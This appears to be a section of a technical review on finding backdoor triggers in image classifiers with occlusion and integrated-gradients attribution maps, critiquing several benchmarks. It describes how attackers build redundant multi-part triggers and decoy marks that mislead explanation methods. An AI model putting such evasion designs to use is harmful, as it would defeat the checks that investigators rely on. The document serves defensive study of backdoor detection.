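When Jain and colleagues blacked out more and more 16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs, a convolutional network increasingly misclassified the photographs as "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first.

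These experiments removed large parts of the image, often in scattered pieces, while a single 32-pixel occlusion window hides 2% of a 224-pixel image. The distortion should therefore be much smaller, but it needn't be zero, and it can favour one class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network labels "healthy" once parts of it are masked, although the tumour is still visible. If the fill pushes answers towards the target class, covering the trigger will lower that class's score too little, and if it pushes them away, the whole map will be too bright.

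To control for the effect of the fill, we can slide the same occluder over the clean twin and subtract the twin's map from the triggered image's map. When the window hides the entire trigger, the two covered pictures are identical, so they have the same logits whatever the fill. For example, if the grey square disturbs the network so much that the speed-limit logit is 1 in both, the logit falls by 9 − 1 = 8 on the triggered image and by 3 − 1 = 2 on the twin. The difference is 6, which is exactly the trigger's effect, because the fill's effect cancels.

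Elsewhere, the difference shows whether the trigger's effect depends on the covered region. If hiding the lettering lowers the logit by 3 on the triggered image and by 1 on the twin, the trigger adds only 4 without the lettering instead of 6. If the fill sets off the backdoor wherever it lands, the twin's logit jumps from 3 to 9 at every position, while the triggered image's logit may stay at 9. The difference is then 6 everywhere, and this flat map reveals the bad fill but can't be used to locate the trigger.

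Without a clean twin, one can slide the occluder over other clean stop signs to see how much damage it usually does. One can also check whether the map changes with the fill. Jain and colleagues tried eight fill colours on a convolutional network with LIME, a method that masks many combinations of regions. The top-ranked regions for different colours overlapped hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. LIME masks much more of the image at once than a sliding window does, but a hot spot that appears under grey and vanishes under blur may still be an artefact of the fill.

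### Retraining answers a different question

Hooker and colleagues answer the objection with a method called remove and retrain. They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the map is good, accuracy should drop sharply, and unfamiliar images can no longer explain the drop.

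The new network is not the one that produced the maps, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. That may be reasonable for comparing attribution methods on ordinary photographs. Yang and colleagues object that a benchmark should not change the model's mapping from inputs to outputs, and this seems decisive for a backdoor, which is a rule stored in one particular set of weights. If the maps correctly flag the yellow squares in the poisoned training images, masking removes those squares and the new network has no trigger to learn, so its good behaviour would be very weak evidence about the suspect network. The test also needs the training set, so an investigator who has only the finished model can't run it.

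Masks can weaken a backdoor even if nobody aims them at the trigger, which is useful for removing the backdoor but not for explaining it. In *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), training with a random 3 × 3 square cut out of each image lowered the attack success rate of a BadNets backdoor from 100% to 28% and that of another type from 100% to 50%. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), training with pieces of other images pasted over the pictures lowered the success rate of a 4 × 4 patch trigger from 100% to 36%.

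Remove and retrain also has a bias that would favor occlusion maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons. This seems to happen because removing solid blocks takes away more of an object than removing scattered pixels. On bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 73% with a random 30% of pixels removed, but 44% with one random rectangle of the same area removed. An occlusion map is made of blocks, so it could do well on this test without being more accurate.

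Two other approaches do not change the trained weights. In one, Jain and colleagues use vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small square patches. These networks can skip patches, so no fill is needed, and their predictions stay stable even when much of the image is missing. A 20-pixel trigger overlaps at least four 16-pixel patches, and all of them must be skipped to remove it. This works only if the suspect model is a transformer and the investigator can change how it processes its input.

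Sridhar and colleagues instead add a correction after the last layer that replaces the logits z with Wz + b. They choose W and b so that masked images get the same predictions as the unmasked originals. On medical data, this often reduced the distortion at least as well as retraining did. However, the correction should not be fitted on triggered images, because it would learn to restore the target class after the occluder has hidden the trigger, which would cancel the effect the map is meant to show. With 1,000 classes, W and b contain about a million parameters, so fitting them on a small set of clean images could easily lead to overfitting.

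### What occlusion can do without access to the model

An advantage of occlusion over integrated gradients is that it needs neither the classifier's weights nor its gradients. It changes the image and measures how the output changes, so someone who can only send images to a classifier over the internet can still make an occlusion map. Occlusion also measures the effect of actually changing each region, whereas integrated gradients divides up one overall change in output.

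How good the map is depends on what the classifier returns. Logits are best. If it returns only probabilities, the gap between two logits is still recoverable, because softmax gives

z_a − z_b = ln(p_a / p_b)

For the triggered stop sign, ln(0.981/0.018) is 4.0, which is the lead of the "speed limit" logit over the "stop" logit. The probabilities don't reveal the separate logits, so we can't tell whether a window lowered the first or raised the second. If a service rounds its probabilities to 100% and 0%, we can't calculate a usable gap. If it returns only a label, the map shows only the positions where the label changes. A window that halves the trigger's effect, taking the logits from 9 and 5 to 6 and 5, would not show up on that map.

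An occlusion map measures only the effect of replacing a region with a particular fill, and *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) notes that it is unclear which fills are neutral. It also changes one region at a time and leaves the rest of the image in place. If either of two yellow squares is enough to trigger the attacker's rule, covering one leaves the speed-limit logit at 9, so both squares can score 0.

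## Triggers with several parts, and why the two maps can disagree

An attacker who uses two yellow squares as a trigger can train the network to label a stop sign "speed limit" only when both squares are present, or when at least one is. Researchers have built both kinds of backdoor. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) uses triggers that each work alone, and contrasts them with an earlier attack that needs all of its separate triggers at once. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024), Li, He and colleagues poisoned the same training data with up to ten kinds of trigger and found that different triggers could coexist in one network, even when they all led to the same target class.

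### Two pixels, three rules

Shrink each square to a single pixel, with brightness a and b. Both are 1 in the triggered image and 0 in the black baseline. If the network needs both pixels, the target logit might be

f(a, b) = 10ab

The logit's gradient with respect to a is 10b. Along the path from black, b equals α, so this gradient rises from 0 to 10 and averages 5. Integrated gradients therefore assigns a score of 5 to both a and b. Covering either one with a black occluder lowers the logit from 10 to 0, so occlusion assigns each a score of 10.

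If either pixel is enough, the logit might be

f(a, b) = 10(a + b − ab)

which equals 10 when one or both pixels are 1. The gradient for a is now 10(1 − b). It falls from 10 to 0 along the path and again averages 5, so integrated gradients gives 5 and 5 as before. But covering a leaves the logit at 10, because b is still there, and covering b does no more. Occlusion gives 0 and 0.

A third rule, 5a + 5b, in which each pixel simply adds its half, completes the comparison:

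| Rule | Integrated gradients, a and b | Drop when a is covered | Drop when b is covered | Drop when both are covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 5 and 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Either suffices | 5 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Each adds half | 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The integrated gradients map is the same in every row, and completeness always holds. Someone who has only this map can't predict whether removing one square from the sign will correct the wrong answer, weaken it or do nothing. Occlusion scores differ between the rules, but when both squares score zero, they look the same as empty background. An investigator who trusted a map made with small occluders could therefore rule out both squares. The same problem occurs with a single square if part of it is enough to trigger the backdoor.

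Redundancy also complicates tests that add a trigger bit by bit. In the either-suffices model, a alone has an occlusion score of 10. When b is added, both scores are 0, although the logit hasn't changed. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) compares the model's predicted probability with how well maps cover the trigger as more of it appears. Some methods covered the trigger less when its share rose from 90% to 100%, contrary to the trend in probability, and the paper treats this as a fault. It may not be a fault in occlusion maps, because removing one part of a redundant trigger changes the output less when the other parts are present.

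### How each method divides a joint effect

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, split a network's output into independent effects, which an input has regardless of the others, and interaction effects, which appear only when several inputs are present together. The both-needed logit, 10ab, consists entirely of an interaction effect. In the either-suffices logit, each pixel has an independent effect of 10, and an interaction effect of −10 keeps the logit at 10 rather than 20 when both are present.

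Both methods provably give an input all of its independent effect, but they treat interactions differently. Single-pixel occlusion assigns the full interaction to every pixel involved, while integrated gradients divides it among them. Under the either-suffices rule, each pixel has an independent effect of 10 and the interaction is −10, so occlusion gives each pixel 10 − 10 = 0 and integrated gradients gives it 10 − 5 = 5. Under the both-needed rule, the independent effect is 0 and the interaction is 10, so occlusion gives each pixel 0 + 10 = 10 and integrated gradients gives it 0 + 5 = 5.

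Integrated gradients needn't divide the credit equally. If the logit is 10a²b, it assigns 6.7 to a and 3.3 to b, because the shares are proportional to the exponents. Covering either pixel still removes the full 10, so the brighter of two spots on the integrated gradients map is not necessarily more important to remove.

Integrated gradients can even give one of the squares no credit. The logit 10·max(a, b) is another rule where either square is enough. If a is 1 and b is 0.9, a is larger than b along the entire path, so a gets all 10 and b gets 0.

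Deng and colleagues propose three principles for dividing effects fairly. One is that the shares of an interaction should add up to the interaction. Integrated gradients satisfies all three, but occlusion counts the same interaction more than once. Requiring fair shares is sensible if the scores are meant to add up. For an investigator, though, the double counting is useful because it separates scores of 10 and 10 from scores of 0 and 0.

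No choice of shares would remove the problem altogether, because two scores are too few to record the three drops in each row of the table. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) considered whether the effect of removing any set of pixels can be predicted by adding up the scores of those pixels. They proved that none of the five methods they studied, which include integrated gradients and single-pixel occlusion, can do this unless the network behaves linearly.

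They also compared the two methods on a handwritten zero, blanking pixels in the order each map ranked them. Blanking occlusion's top pixels lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, those chosen by integrated gradients had lowered it more. They concluded that occlusion better describes the effect of each pixel in isolation, while integrated gradients better captures the combined effect of several pixels.

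Averaging over more combinations doesn't reveal the rule either. Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as a single term of the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and averages a patch's contribution over all the ways of hiding the other patches. With the either-suffices rule, a adds 10 if b is hidden and 0 if b is visible, for an average of 5. With the both-needed rule, a adds 0 if b is hidden and 10 if b is visible, so the average is also 5.

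A good benchmark result can hide this weakness. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) trained small networks on random logical formulae and compared maps with the true responsibility of each variable. On one set of formulae, with three to ten variables, integrated gradients diverged from the true values by 0.06 to 0.11, against 0.14 to 0.27 for Shapley values, where 0 is a perfect match. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) defines responsibility as 1/k, where k is roughly the number of variables that have to change together to alter the answer. Each pixel in a two-pixel trigger therefore has a responsibility of 1 if both are needed and 1/2 if either suffices. But the divergence compares only relative shares, which are half and half in both cases, so integrated gradients would score perfectly on both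 models even though its maps don't distinguish them.

### Covering several parts at once

Occlusion can measure the interaction directly if one extra run covers both pixels:

interaction = drop for a + drop for b − drop for both

This gives 10 + 10 − 10 = 10 when both parts are needed, 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 when either suffices, and 5 + 5 − 10 = 0 when each adds half. A positive result means the parts depend on each other, and a negative result means one can substitute for the other. Two occluders also distort a real image more than one does, so the correction with the clean twin matters more here.

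Covering two regions at once takes a lot of computation because we don't know which two to cover. The 169 window positions in the earlier example form 14,196 pairs and 790,244 triples. A coarser grid of 7 × 7 patches has only 1,176 pairs, but more than 500 trillion combinations of all sizes. A single larger occluder takes much less computation and works if the squares are close together. If they are at opposite edges of the sign, an occluder large enough to cover both also hides the sign.

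Another quick test is to mask everything except one region. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, call a region sufficient if it produces the original answer with the rest of the image masked, and necessary if masking it changes the answer. They also require the region to be as small as possible. Under the either-suffices rule, each square is sufficient and neither is necessary, while under the both-needed rule, each is necessary and neither is sufficient. Masking everything outside the window at every position takes another 169 runs. Kelly and Chockler's search takes about six seconds per image on ResNet50, a common classifier.

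However, a picture that is almost all grey is unlike anything in the training set, and a backdoor that requires a square on a sign may not respond to a square alone. A sufficient region can also stop being sufficient when more of the photograph is restored. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, the network classified both a full photograph and a small set of its pixels as a ladybug, but when a few more of the photograph's pixels were added to the small set, it classified the result as an eft, a young newt.

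Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, use an attribution map to narrow the search. They divide the image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, take the ten that the map ranks highest and try combinations of those. Testing each of the ten patches and all 45 pairs takes 55 runs, while testing every combination takes about a thousand.

For a suspected backdoor, the shortlist should come at least partly from integrated gradients, because a single-window occlusion map would score two redundant squares 0 and exclude both from the search. If integrated gradients highlights only one of them, as in the max example, the investigator can cover that square and compute the map again. Covering a raises b's score from 0 to 9.

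Shitole and colleagues found redundancy in ordinary photographs too. They looked for the smallest regions that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence, and report an average of nearly two non-overlapping regions per image, although their own breakdown shows just one in 79% of images. Two regions that can each produce the answer are therefore not in themselves a sign of a backdoor.

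Many networks will fall between the rules in the table. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) removes patches one after another from a minimal sufficient region and counts how many of the reduced versions keep at least half the original confidence. If few do, the patches work like parts that are all needed, whereas if many do, each patch adds some evidence of its own.

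### Scores for pairs

Some methods calculate interactions without covering pairs. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply integrated gradients to its own scores, which measures how much one input affects the importance of another. They call the method Integrated Hessians. For two different inputs, the pair score is

Γ_ij = (x_i − x'_i)(x_j − x'_j) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x' + αβ(x − x')) / ∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ

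The second derivative is 10 for the both-needed rule and −10 for the either-suffices rule, and the average of αβ is 1/4. The pair of trigger pixels therefore scores 2.5 under the first rule and −2.5 under the second, so the sign distinguishes two rules that look the same in the ordinary map.

ReLU networks are made of linear pieces, where the second derivative is 0, so the method would find no interactions. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation, which requires no retraining. An investigator should check that the trigger in a suspect model still works after the replacement. A 224 × 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, so in practice the investigator would have to group pixels or limit the calculation to a few suspicious regions.

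Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, found the same advantage on artificial data built from logical rules. Every method they tested that gives one score per input missed needed information in some situations, while pair scores helped distinguish the rules. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) goes beyond pairs and describes the network's output on one image as a sum of AND and OR rules over any number of patches. The method hides a patch by replacing its features in an early layer, so it needs access to the model's internals. It also uses every combination of hidden patches, so ten patches require 1,024 versions of the image.

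### Decoys and Xplain

An attacker can also add a decoy, a mark that the network learns to recognise but that should not change its answer. Kumari and colleagues trained a network on correctly labelled images with a decoy, and on images with both the decoy and a true trigger, labelled as the target class. With small patches, the decoy produced the target answer 0.02% of the time and the true trigger 98.35%. They observed that integrated gradients and the other path methods they tested overemphasised the decoy on images containing both.

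A small model shows how this can happen. Let d be the brightness of the decoy and t that of the trigger, with a target logit of

f(d, t) = 10t − 12d(1 − d)t

The decoy has no effect at full strength, because d(1 − d) is 0 when d is 0 or 1. A half-faded decoy does have an effect, and the path from black passes through images with half-faded decoys, so integrated gradients gives the decoy 2 and the trigger 8. Occlusion gives them 0 and 10, which better predict the effect of removing each mark.

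In a second experiment, the target answer required two patches together. One patch alone produced it 2.42% of the time, the other 3.39%, and the two together 98.94%. Kumari and colleagues report that only their own method, Xplain, was not misled when a single patch was present.

The other methods may not have been wrong here. In the 10ab model, integrated gradients gives a lone patch 0, because the gradient for a is 0 along the whole path when b is absent. But if the real logit were closer to 2a + 2b + 6ab, a lone patch would raise it by 2. That could easily be too little to change the answer, but a map of the logit should still show it. The percentages count answers, so we can't use them to tell which model is closer to the truth.

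The noise that Xplain adds to integrated gradients is speckle, which is random noise multiplied by each pixel's value. With the second copy of the baseline, the images along its path are

p = x' + α(x' + α(x − x' + g)), with g = x + noise·x

Kumari and colleagues say that the noise keeps gradients from saturating and exposes connections between features, and that the extra baseline makes the result independent of the choice of baseline. But with an all-zero baseline, the second baseline adds only zeros and the formula reduces to α²(2x + noise·x), so the path ends at a speckled image about twice as bright as the original. Xplain also multiplies each gradient by x_i − x'_i, so a black trigger pixel on a black baseline still scores 0.

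Kumari and colleagues state an altered form of completeness, in which the scores add up to the output at the end of Xplain's path minus the output on the baseline. The total therefore describes the brighter, speckled image rather than the triggered one. Their formula doesn't guarantee even that total. For example, with one pixel of brightness 1, a logit equal to 10 times the pixel's brightness, a black baseline and a noise value of 0, the path ends at brightness 2, so the score should be 20. The formula multiplies a gradient of 10 by a change of 1, which gives 10.

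To show how features are related, they add a score based partly on whether two features' attributions, each divided by the feature's value, rise and fall together. This doesn't measure whether the features need each other. With ordinary integrated gradients, a's attribution divided by its value is 5b under the both-needed rule and 10 − 5b under the either-suffices rule, with matching expressions for b. The two rules give the same covariance and variances, so this part of the score can't distinguish them.

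The experimental evidence on backdoors is also thin. Xplain beats integrated gradients on standard tests that reveal or remove the highest-ranked pixels, but those tests used ImageNet networks with no backdoor. The comparison on triggers consists of example maps, with no count of how often each method found the trigger over many images. In the examples with a single trigger, integrated gradients highlighted it well, and Kumari and colleagues fault the map mainly for giving too little weight to the rest of the picture. They compare Xplain only with other path methods, not with the simple check of covering the decoy and the true trigger in turn and recording the target logit each time.

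## How well the maps find a visible patch

Nobody can look up which pixels a network used for an ordinary prediction. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a paradox. People want explanations because they don't know precisely how the model behaves, but they need that knowledge to judge an explanation. Removing the highest-ranked pixels to test a map produces images unlike those the network was trained on, and retraining on those images can make a good map look bad. The usual procedure deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with strongly negative scores remain. Many of them belong to the object, and the new network can learn from them.

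An image with a planted patch differs from its clean copy only inside the patch, so any change in the classifier's answer must come from the patch. The researcher knows the patch's exact position and can compare the map with it without retraining the classifier.

Lin and colleagues and Casper and colleagues both tested how well occlusion maps find a visible patch, using ImageNet classifiers. Only Casper and colleagues also tested integrated gradients. The two groups' results for occlusion are nearly opposite, which may be partly because they scored the maps differently.

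### Three ways to score a map

Lin and colleagues turn each map into a box. They smooth the map, run an edge detector over it, and draw the smallest rectangle that contains all the edges. They then compare this box B with the box B_T around the real trigger:

overlap = area(B ∩ B_T) / area(B ∪ B_T)

Intersection over union is 1 when the box drawn from the map matches the trigger's box exactly and 0 when the two don't overlap. A box of the right size that is shifted 30 pixels sideways from a 60-pixel-wide trigger scores 0.33. The researchers acknowledge that the method only suits single triggers. Two patches at opposite ends of a stop sign would produce one box around most of the sign.

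They also use a recovery test, in which they replace the pixels inside the map's box with those of the clean twin and check whether the network returns to the true class. The recovery rate is the share of images for which it does. A box around the whole image always passes, because it restores the original photograph, which the network classified correctly. A high recovery rate is therefore only impressive if the box is reasonably small.

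They also report the share of pixels that still differ from the clean twin after the repair. This share rises with trigger size, which they interpret as a sign that the methods are bad at finding large triggers. But part of the rise occurs because larger triggers cover more of the image. Missing half of a 60×60-pixel trigger leaves 3.6% of a 224×224-pixel image wrong, while missing half of a 20×20-pixel trigger leaves 0.4% wrong.

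Casper and colleagues don't draw a box. They make a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and compute its correlation with the map, pixel by pixel. When the patch covers a share q of the image, the correlation is

r = (m_in − m_out) × √(q(1 − q)) / σ

where m_in and m_out are the average scores inside and outside the patch, and σ is the standard deviation of all the scores.

One map can do well on one measure and terribly on another. Here are four invented maps for a 64-pixel patch in the corner of a 224-pixel image, with each box drawn tightly around everything the map marks:

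| What the map marks | Box overlap | Correlation | Recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch exactly | 1.00 | 1.00 | Passes |
| The patch and an 8-pixel speck in the opposite corner | 0.08 | 0.99 | Passes |
| The patch, with scores alternating between +5 and −4 | 1.00 | 0.11 | Passes |
| One quarter of the patch | 0.25 | 0.48 | Depends on the network |

The speck stretches the box across the entire image but hardly affects the correlation. The alternating scores lower the correlation because they nearly cancel in m_in and make σ large, but they have little effect on the box.

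### Patches in a corner and patches anywhere

Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in 36 models, using three network designs (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50). Half of the models had one target class and a grey-scale square trigger 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The others had eight target classes, each with a trigger that differed from the rest in colour, shape or texture. The trigger was always in the bottom-right corner in half of each group and randomly positioned in the other half.

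They drew 100 test photographs and kept those that the network classified correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it. Besides occlusion, they tested six methods:

- plain gradients
- guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the layers
- Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer
- a combination of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation
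- feature ablation, which covers preset groups of pixels
- LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for many masked copies of the image and uses its weights as scores

In one example, a yellow square in the corner of the image made a network classify a harvester as a tench, a kind of fish. The square is obvious to a human, but the map highlighted the hay.

The 2021 conference paper has the same scores as the 2020 preprint. For occlusion on the single-target models, averaging them over the three networks gives:

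| Trigger width | Overlap, corner | Overlap, random position | Recovery, corner | Recovery, random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 0.50 | 0.47 | 84% | 79% |
| 40 pixels | 0.34 | 0.25 | 43% | 46% |
| 60 pixels | 0.54 | 0.15 | 70% | 26% |

Occlusion's recovery rate dropped most sharply on ResNet-50, from 92% with the 60-pixel trigger in the corner to 15% with the trigger at random positions. Its overlap fell from 0.54 to 0.11. The random-position results were both the lowest of all seven methods. A box the same size as the trigger would have to be 48 pixels off to have an overlap of 0.11.

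The models with eight targets had the same weakness. Occlusion recovered 98% of the images on average when the trigger was in the corner and 76% when it was not, and the overlap fell from 0.64 to 0.38.

Lin and colleagues blame the window's fixed steps, and some of their other results fit this explanation. Feature ablation, which also uses preset regions, did worse on random positions too. Plain gradients don't use regions, and their average overlap on the single-target models was higher at random positions (0.51) than in the corner (0.42), so random triggers aren't harder for every method.

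But a misalignment of a few pixels should matter most for small triggers, and the table shows almost no gap for those. On ResNet-50, occlusion maps even overlapped the 20-pixel trigger better at random positions (0.68) than in the corner (0.50). Another possibility is that a network trained on large squares in random places learns to respond to any piece of such a square. Covering one piece would then change little, as with the redundant triggers in the previous section. We can't tell from the published scores which explanation is right.

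LIME did best on the recovery test. On the 18 single-target models, its average recovery rate was 82%, compared with 58% for occlusion, and it came first or joint first on eight. On the 18 models with several targets, it came first or joint first on 14. Lin and colleagues write that it reached 100% on almost all of these, but their table shows exactly 100% on ten and at least 96% on 16. Occlusion reached 100% on six, all with the trigger in the corner.

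They conclude that only LIME can uncover the entire trigger, which is hard to reconcile with its overlap scores. Those scores averaged 0.43 on the single-target models, not far above occlusion's 0.37. For triggers that differed in shape and sat in the corner, LIME's recovery rate was 100% on all three networks, but its overlap was only 0.17 or 0.18. Either its boxes were more than five times too big, or they covered only a small part of the trigger, which happened to be the part that mattered.

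Some of the recovery rates seem to be based on very few images. For shape triggers at random positions, every rate on VGG-16 is a multiple of one quarter, and every rate on ResNet-50 is a multiple of one seventh. This would be expected if only about four images had passed the selection for VGG-16 and about seven for ResNet-50.

### Beating an edge detector

Casper and colleagues used four small pictures as patch triggers: a smiley, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. Each was 64 pixels wide and appeared at random positions. They varied the colours, added noise and blurred the borders so that the network could not just learn to detect a sharp outline. They poisoned one training image in 3,000 and reached attack success rates between 92% and 98%. They then ran 16 attribution methods, including integrated gradients and occlusion, on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, using 100 photographs that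 contained a trigger.

For comparison, they also scored a simple edge detector, which marks sharp changes in the image and doesn't use the network. A strawberry pasted onto a photograph has many edges, so the detector's output correlates somewhat with the patch's location. If an attribution method doesn't score higher than the detector, its map is no better at locating the patch than a map of the image's edges.

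In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) study methods that change the rules of the backward pass, such as guided backpropagation. They prove that for a network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough neurons, the resulting map is approximately the input image. Such a map would show a conspicuous patch even if the network had never learned a backdoor. Lin and colleagues did not include an edge detector in their comparison, so guided backpropagation's good overlap scores may partly reflect how visible the squares were. The recovery test can't rule this out, because a box that covers the trigger removes it even if the map highlighted the patch only because it was visible.

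In the test by Casper and colleagues, only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, not including integrated gradients, beat the detector by modest margins on average: plain gradients, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling.

The correlation score may partly explain that. The maps had values from −1 to 1, so they could keep their signs, and integrated gradients often gives neighbouring pixels large scores of opposite sign. In the invented example above, such a map has a correlation of only 0.11, although every score in it lies inside the patch. Averaging neighbouring pixels would turn the +5s and −4s into an even 0.5 across the patch and bring the correlation close to 1. Occlusion already averages this way, because each window covers many pixels.

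The result therefore counts against raw integrated gradients maps made with default settings. It is weaker evidence about how well the method works with smoothing or a better baseline. The section on faint triggers describes Yang and colleagues' more detailed tests of integration methods.

Casper and colleagues also point out that a network tends to learn a planted trigger more strongly than an ordinary association, so finding one may be easier than debugging a real model. If a method fails to find a planted trigger even when it is given the triggered images, it may well fail on harder cases too.

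They then tested nine tools that need no triggered images and synthesise patterns that push the network towards the target class. People who saw these patterns had to pick the real trigger from eight options. Even with the best individual tools, they chose correctly less than 50% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

### Why the studies disagree about occlusion

Patch placement and size can't explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. Casper and colleagues used 64-pixel patches at random positions, and one of their networks was a ResNet-50. In Lin and colleagues' closest test, which used a 60-pixel square at random positions on the same kind of network, occlusion came last.

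The appearance of the triggers is a more likely explanation. A plain grey square looks the same throughout, so a network may recognise it from whatever part the window leaves exposed. A strawberry or a smiley has distinct parts, and hiding some of them may disrupt recognition more. A grey occluder can also look like part of a grey trigger, but not like part of a clownfish trigger.

Window settings could matter too. Lin and colleagues say that settings other than the defaults might have given better results.

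The scoring method also affects the results. The box has to contain every edge in the map, so one stray blob can greatly reduce the overlap of an otherwise good occlusion map while barely lowering its correlation.

Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, show how much the scoring can matter. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign images, with triggers made of a few white pixels. They scored the same seven methods with the procedure of Lin and colleagues and then with their own, which makes three changes:

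- It takes absolute values for all the methods. The original procedure did so for only some of them.
- It selects the M highest-scoring pixels, where M is the number of pixels in the trigger. The original used a fixed threshold, which can select very different amounts of different maps.
- It compares those pixels with the trigger directly, without drawing a box.

Under the new scoring, LIME went from joint last to first on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Its overlap with a square trigger in the corner of CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.002 to 0.979. Occlusion, which had been first on CIFAR-10 and second on GTSRB, came second on both. Ya and colleagues attribute most of the change to how pixels are selected.

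Their scoring procedure also has problems. It uses the size of the trigger, which an investigator doesn't know. A map gets a perfect score if its nine brightest pixels are the right ones, even when the next fifty are almost as bright and would point an investigator to the wrong part of the image. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation also have identical scores, to three decimals, in every rescored test, which is strange for two different methods and may indicate a mistake in the code. Still, the ranking of methods can reverse when only the scoring changes, so it is a weak basis for choosing one.

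### Does the whole patch count?

All of these scores use the whole patch as the correct region. The poisoned image differs from its clean twin only inside the patch, but the network may not use every pixel there.

Lin and colleagues note that a model "may not rely on the whole trigger area". In one AlexNet example, the box matched a small trigger almost perfectly, but the few trigger pixels it missed were enough to cause the error.

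Overlap scores can be too low or too high when the network doesn't need the whole patch. Suppose the network uses only the upper-left quarter of a 60-by-60-pixel patch. A map that marks exactly this quarter is completely right and passes the recovery test, but its overlap is only 0.25. Suppose instead that any thin strip of the patch is enough to trigger the backdoor. A map that marks 50 of the 60 columns has an overlap of 0.83 but fails the recovery test, because the other ten columns still trigger the backdoor.

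The published results contain similar mismatches between overlap and recovery. For textured triggers in the corner on VGG-16, feature ablation had a fairly good overlap of 0.63 but recovered only 49% of the images. For the 20-pixel corner trigger on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM recovered all the images with an overlap of only 0.16. Lin and colleagues explain that Grad-CAM's boxes on this network covered the entire trigger. The low overlap means the boxes also covered a large area outside it.

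Ya and colleagues also tested the assumption by using an optimisation method to generate 1,000 small patterns that send images to the target class of a backdoored network. On CIFAR-10, all 1,000 were at least about as effective as the real trigger, but only 42% overlapped it by more than 0.3. When they made maps of images carrying some of the generated patterns, the rankings changed again, and LIME fell from first to third on GTSRB.

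Ya and colleagues conclude that the original trigger is an unreliable standard for judging maps, but this doesn't quite follow from their experiment. A map explains the network's output for one image, and a pattern that isn't in that image can't have caused the output. The generated patterns may not belong to the backdoor, since similar patterns can fool networks that nobody has tampered with, and Ya and colleagues admit that it may be impossible to tell the two kinds apart. The experiment does suggest that the network responds to more patterns than the attacker intended, which makes it more likely that part of the trigger would be enough to change its decision.

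To fix this, they repeatedly search during training for the strongest pattern that differs from the real trigger and teach the network to ignore it. On CIFAR-10, only 63 of 1,000 generated patterns still worked after this training, and all 63 overlapped the real trigger by more than 0.3. The training also lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 78%, which matters little for a network used only to test maps. LIME again came first and occlusion second on both datasets, so for these small triggers the ranking doesn't seem to depend on how loose the rule is.

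The patch's footprint can also be smaller than the area that affects the decision. Two of the four patches that Casper and colleagues planted each worked on only one class of object. The green star, for example, was meant to make the network label wallets, but no other objects, as orangutans, so the network had to recognise the wallet as well as the star. Covering the wallet could lower the orangutan logit as much as covering the star does. An occlusion map that marked both would then be correct, but marking the wallet would lower its correlation with the star's mask.

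### Vision transformers

These tests all use convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which use attention to combine information from different parts of the image, may be an easier case. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) found that interpretation methods highlighted the trigger on transformers but not on convolutional networks. They used this finding to build a defence that blocks out the highlighted part of each test image, which greatly reduced the attack success rate. Their negative result for convolutional networks doesn't necessarily apply to every method, since occlusion worked well for Casper and colleagues.

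*DetectViT* (2026) offers a possible reason for the difference. A transformer has many attention heads, which normally pick up different aspects of a picture. In a backdoored transformer, a visible local trigger makes them all attend to the same small region. An attention map records where the heads take information from, not whether that information raises the target logit, so it isn't an attribution map. But a trigger that dominates the attention of every head should be hard for an attribution method to miss. With faint triggers, the heads respond differently from one another, and the backdoor depends on many weak contributions from all over the image.

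## Faint, spread-out and image-specific triggers

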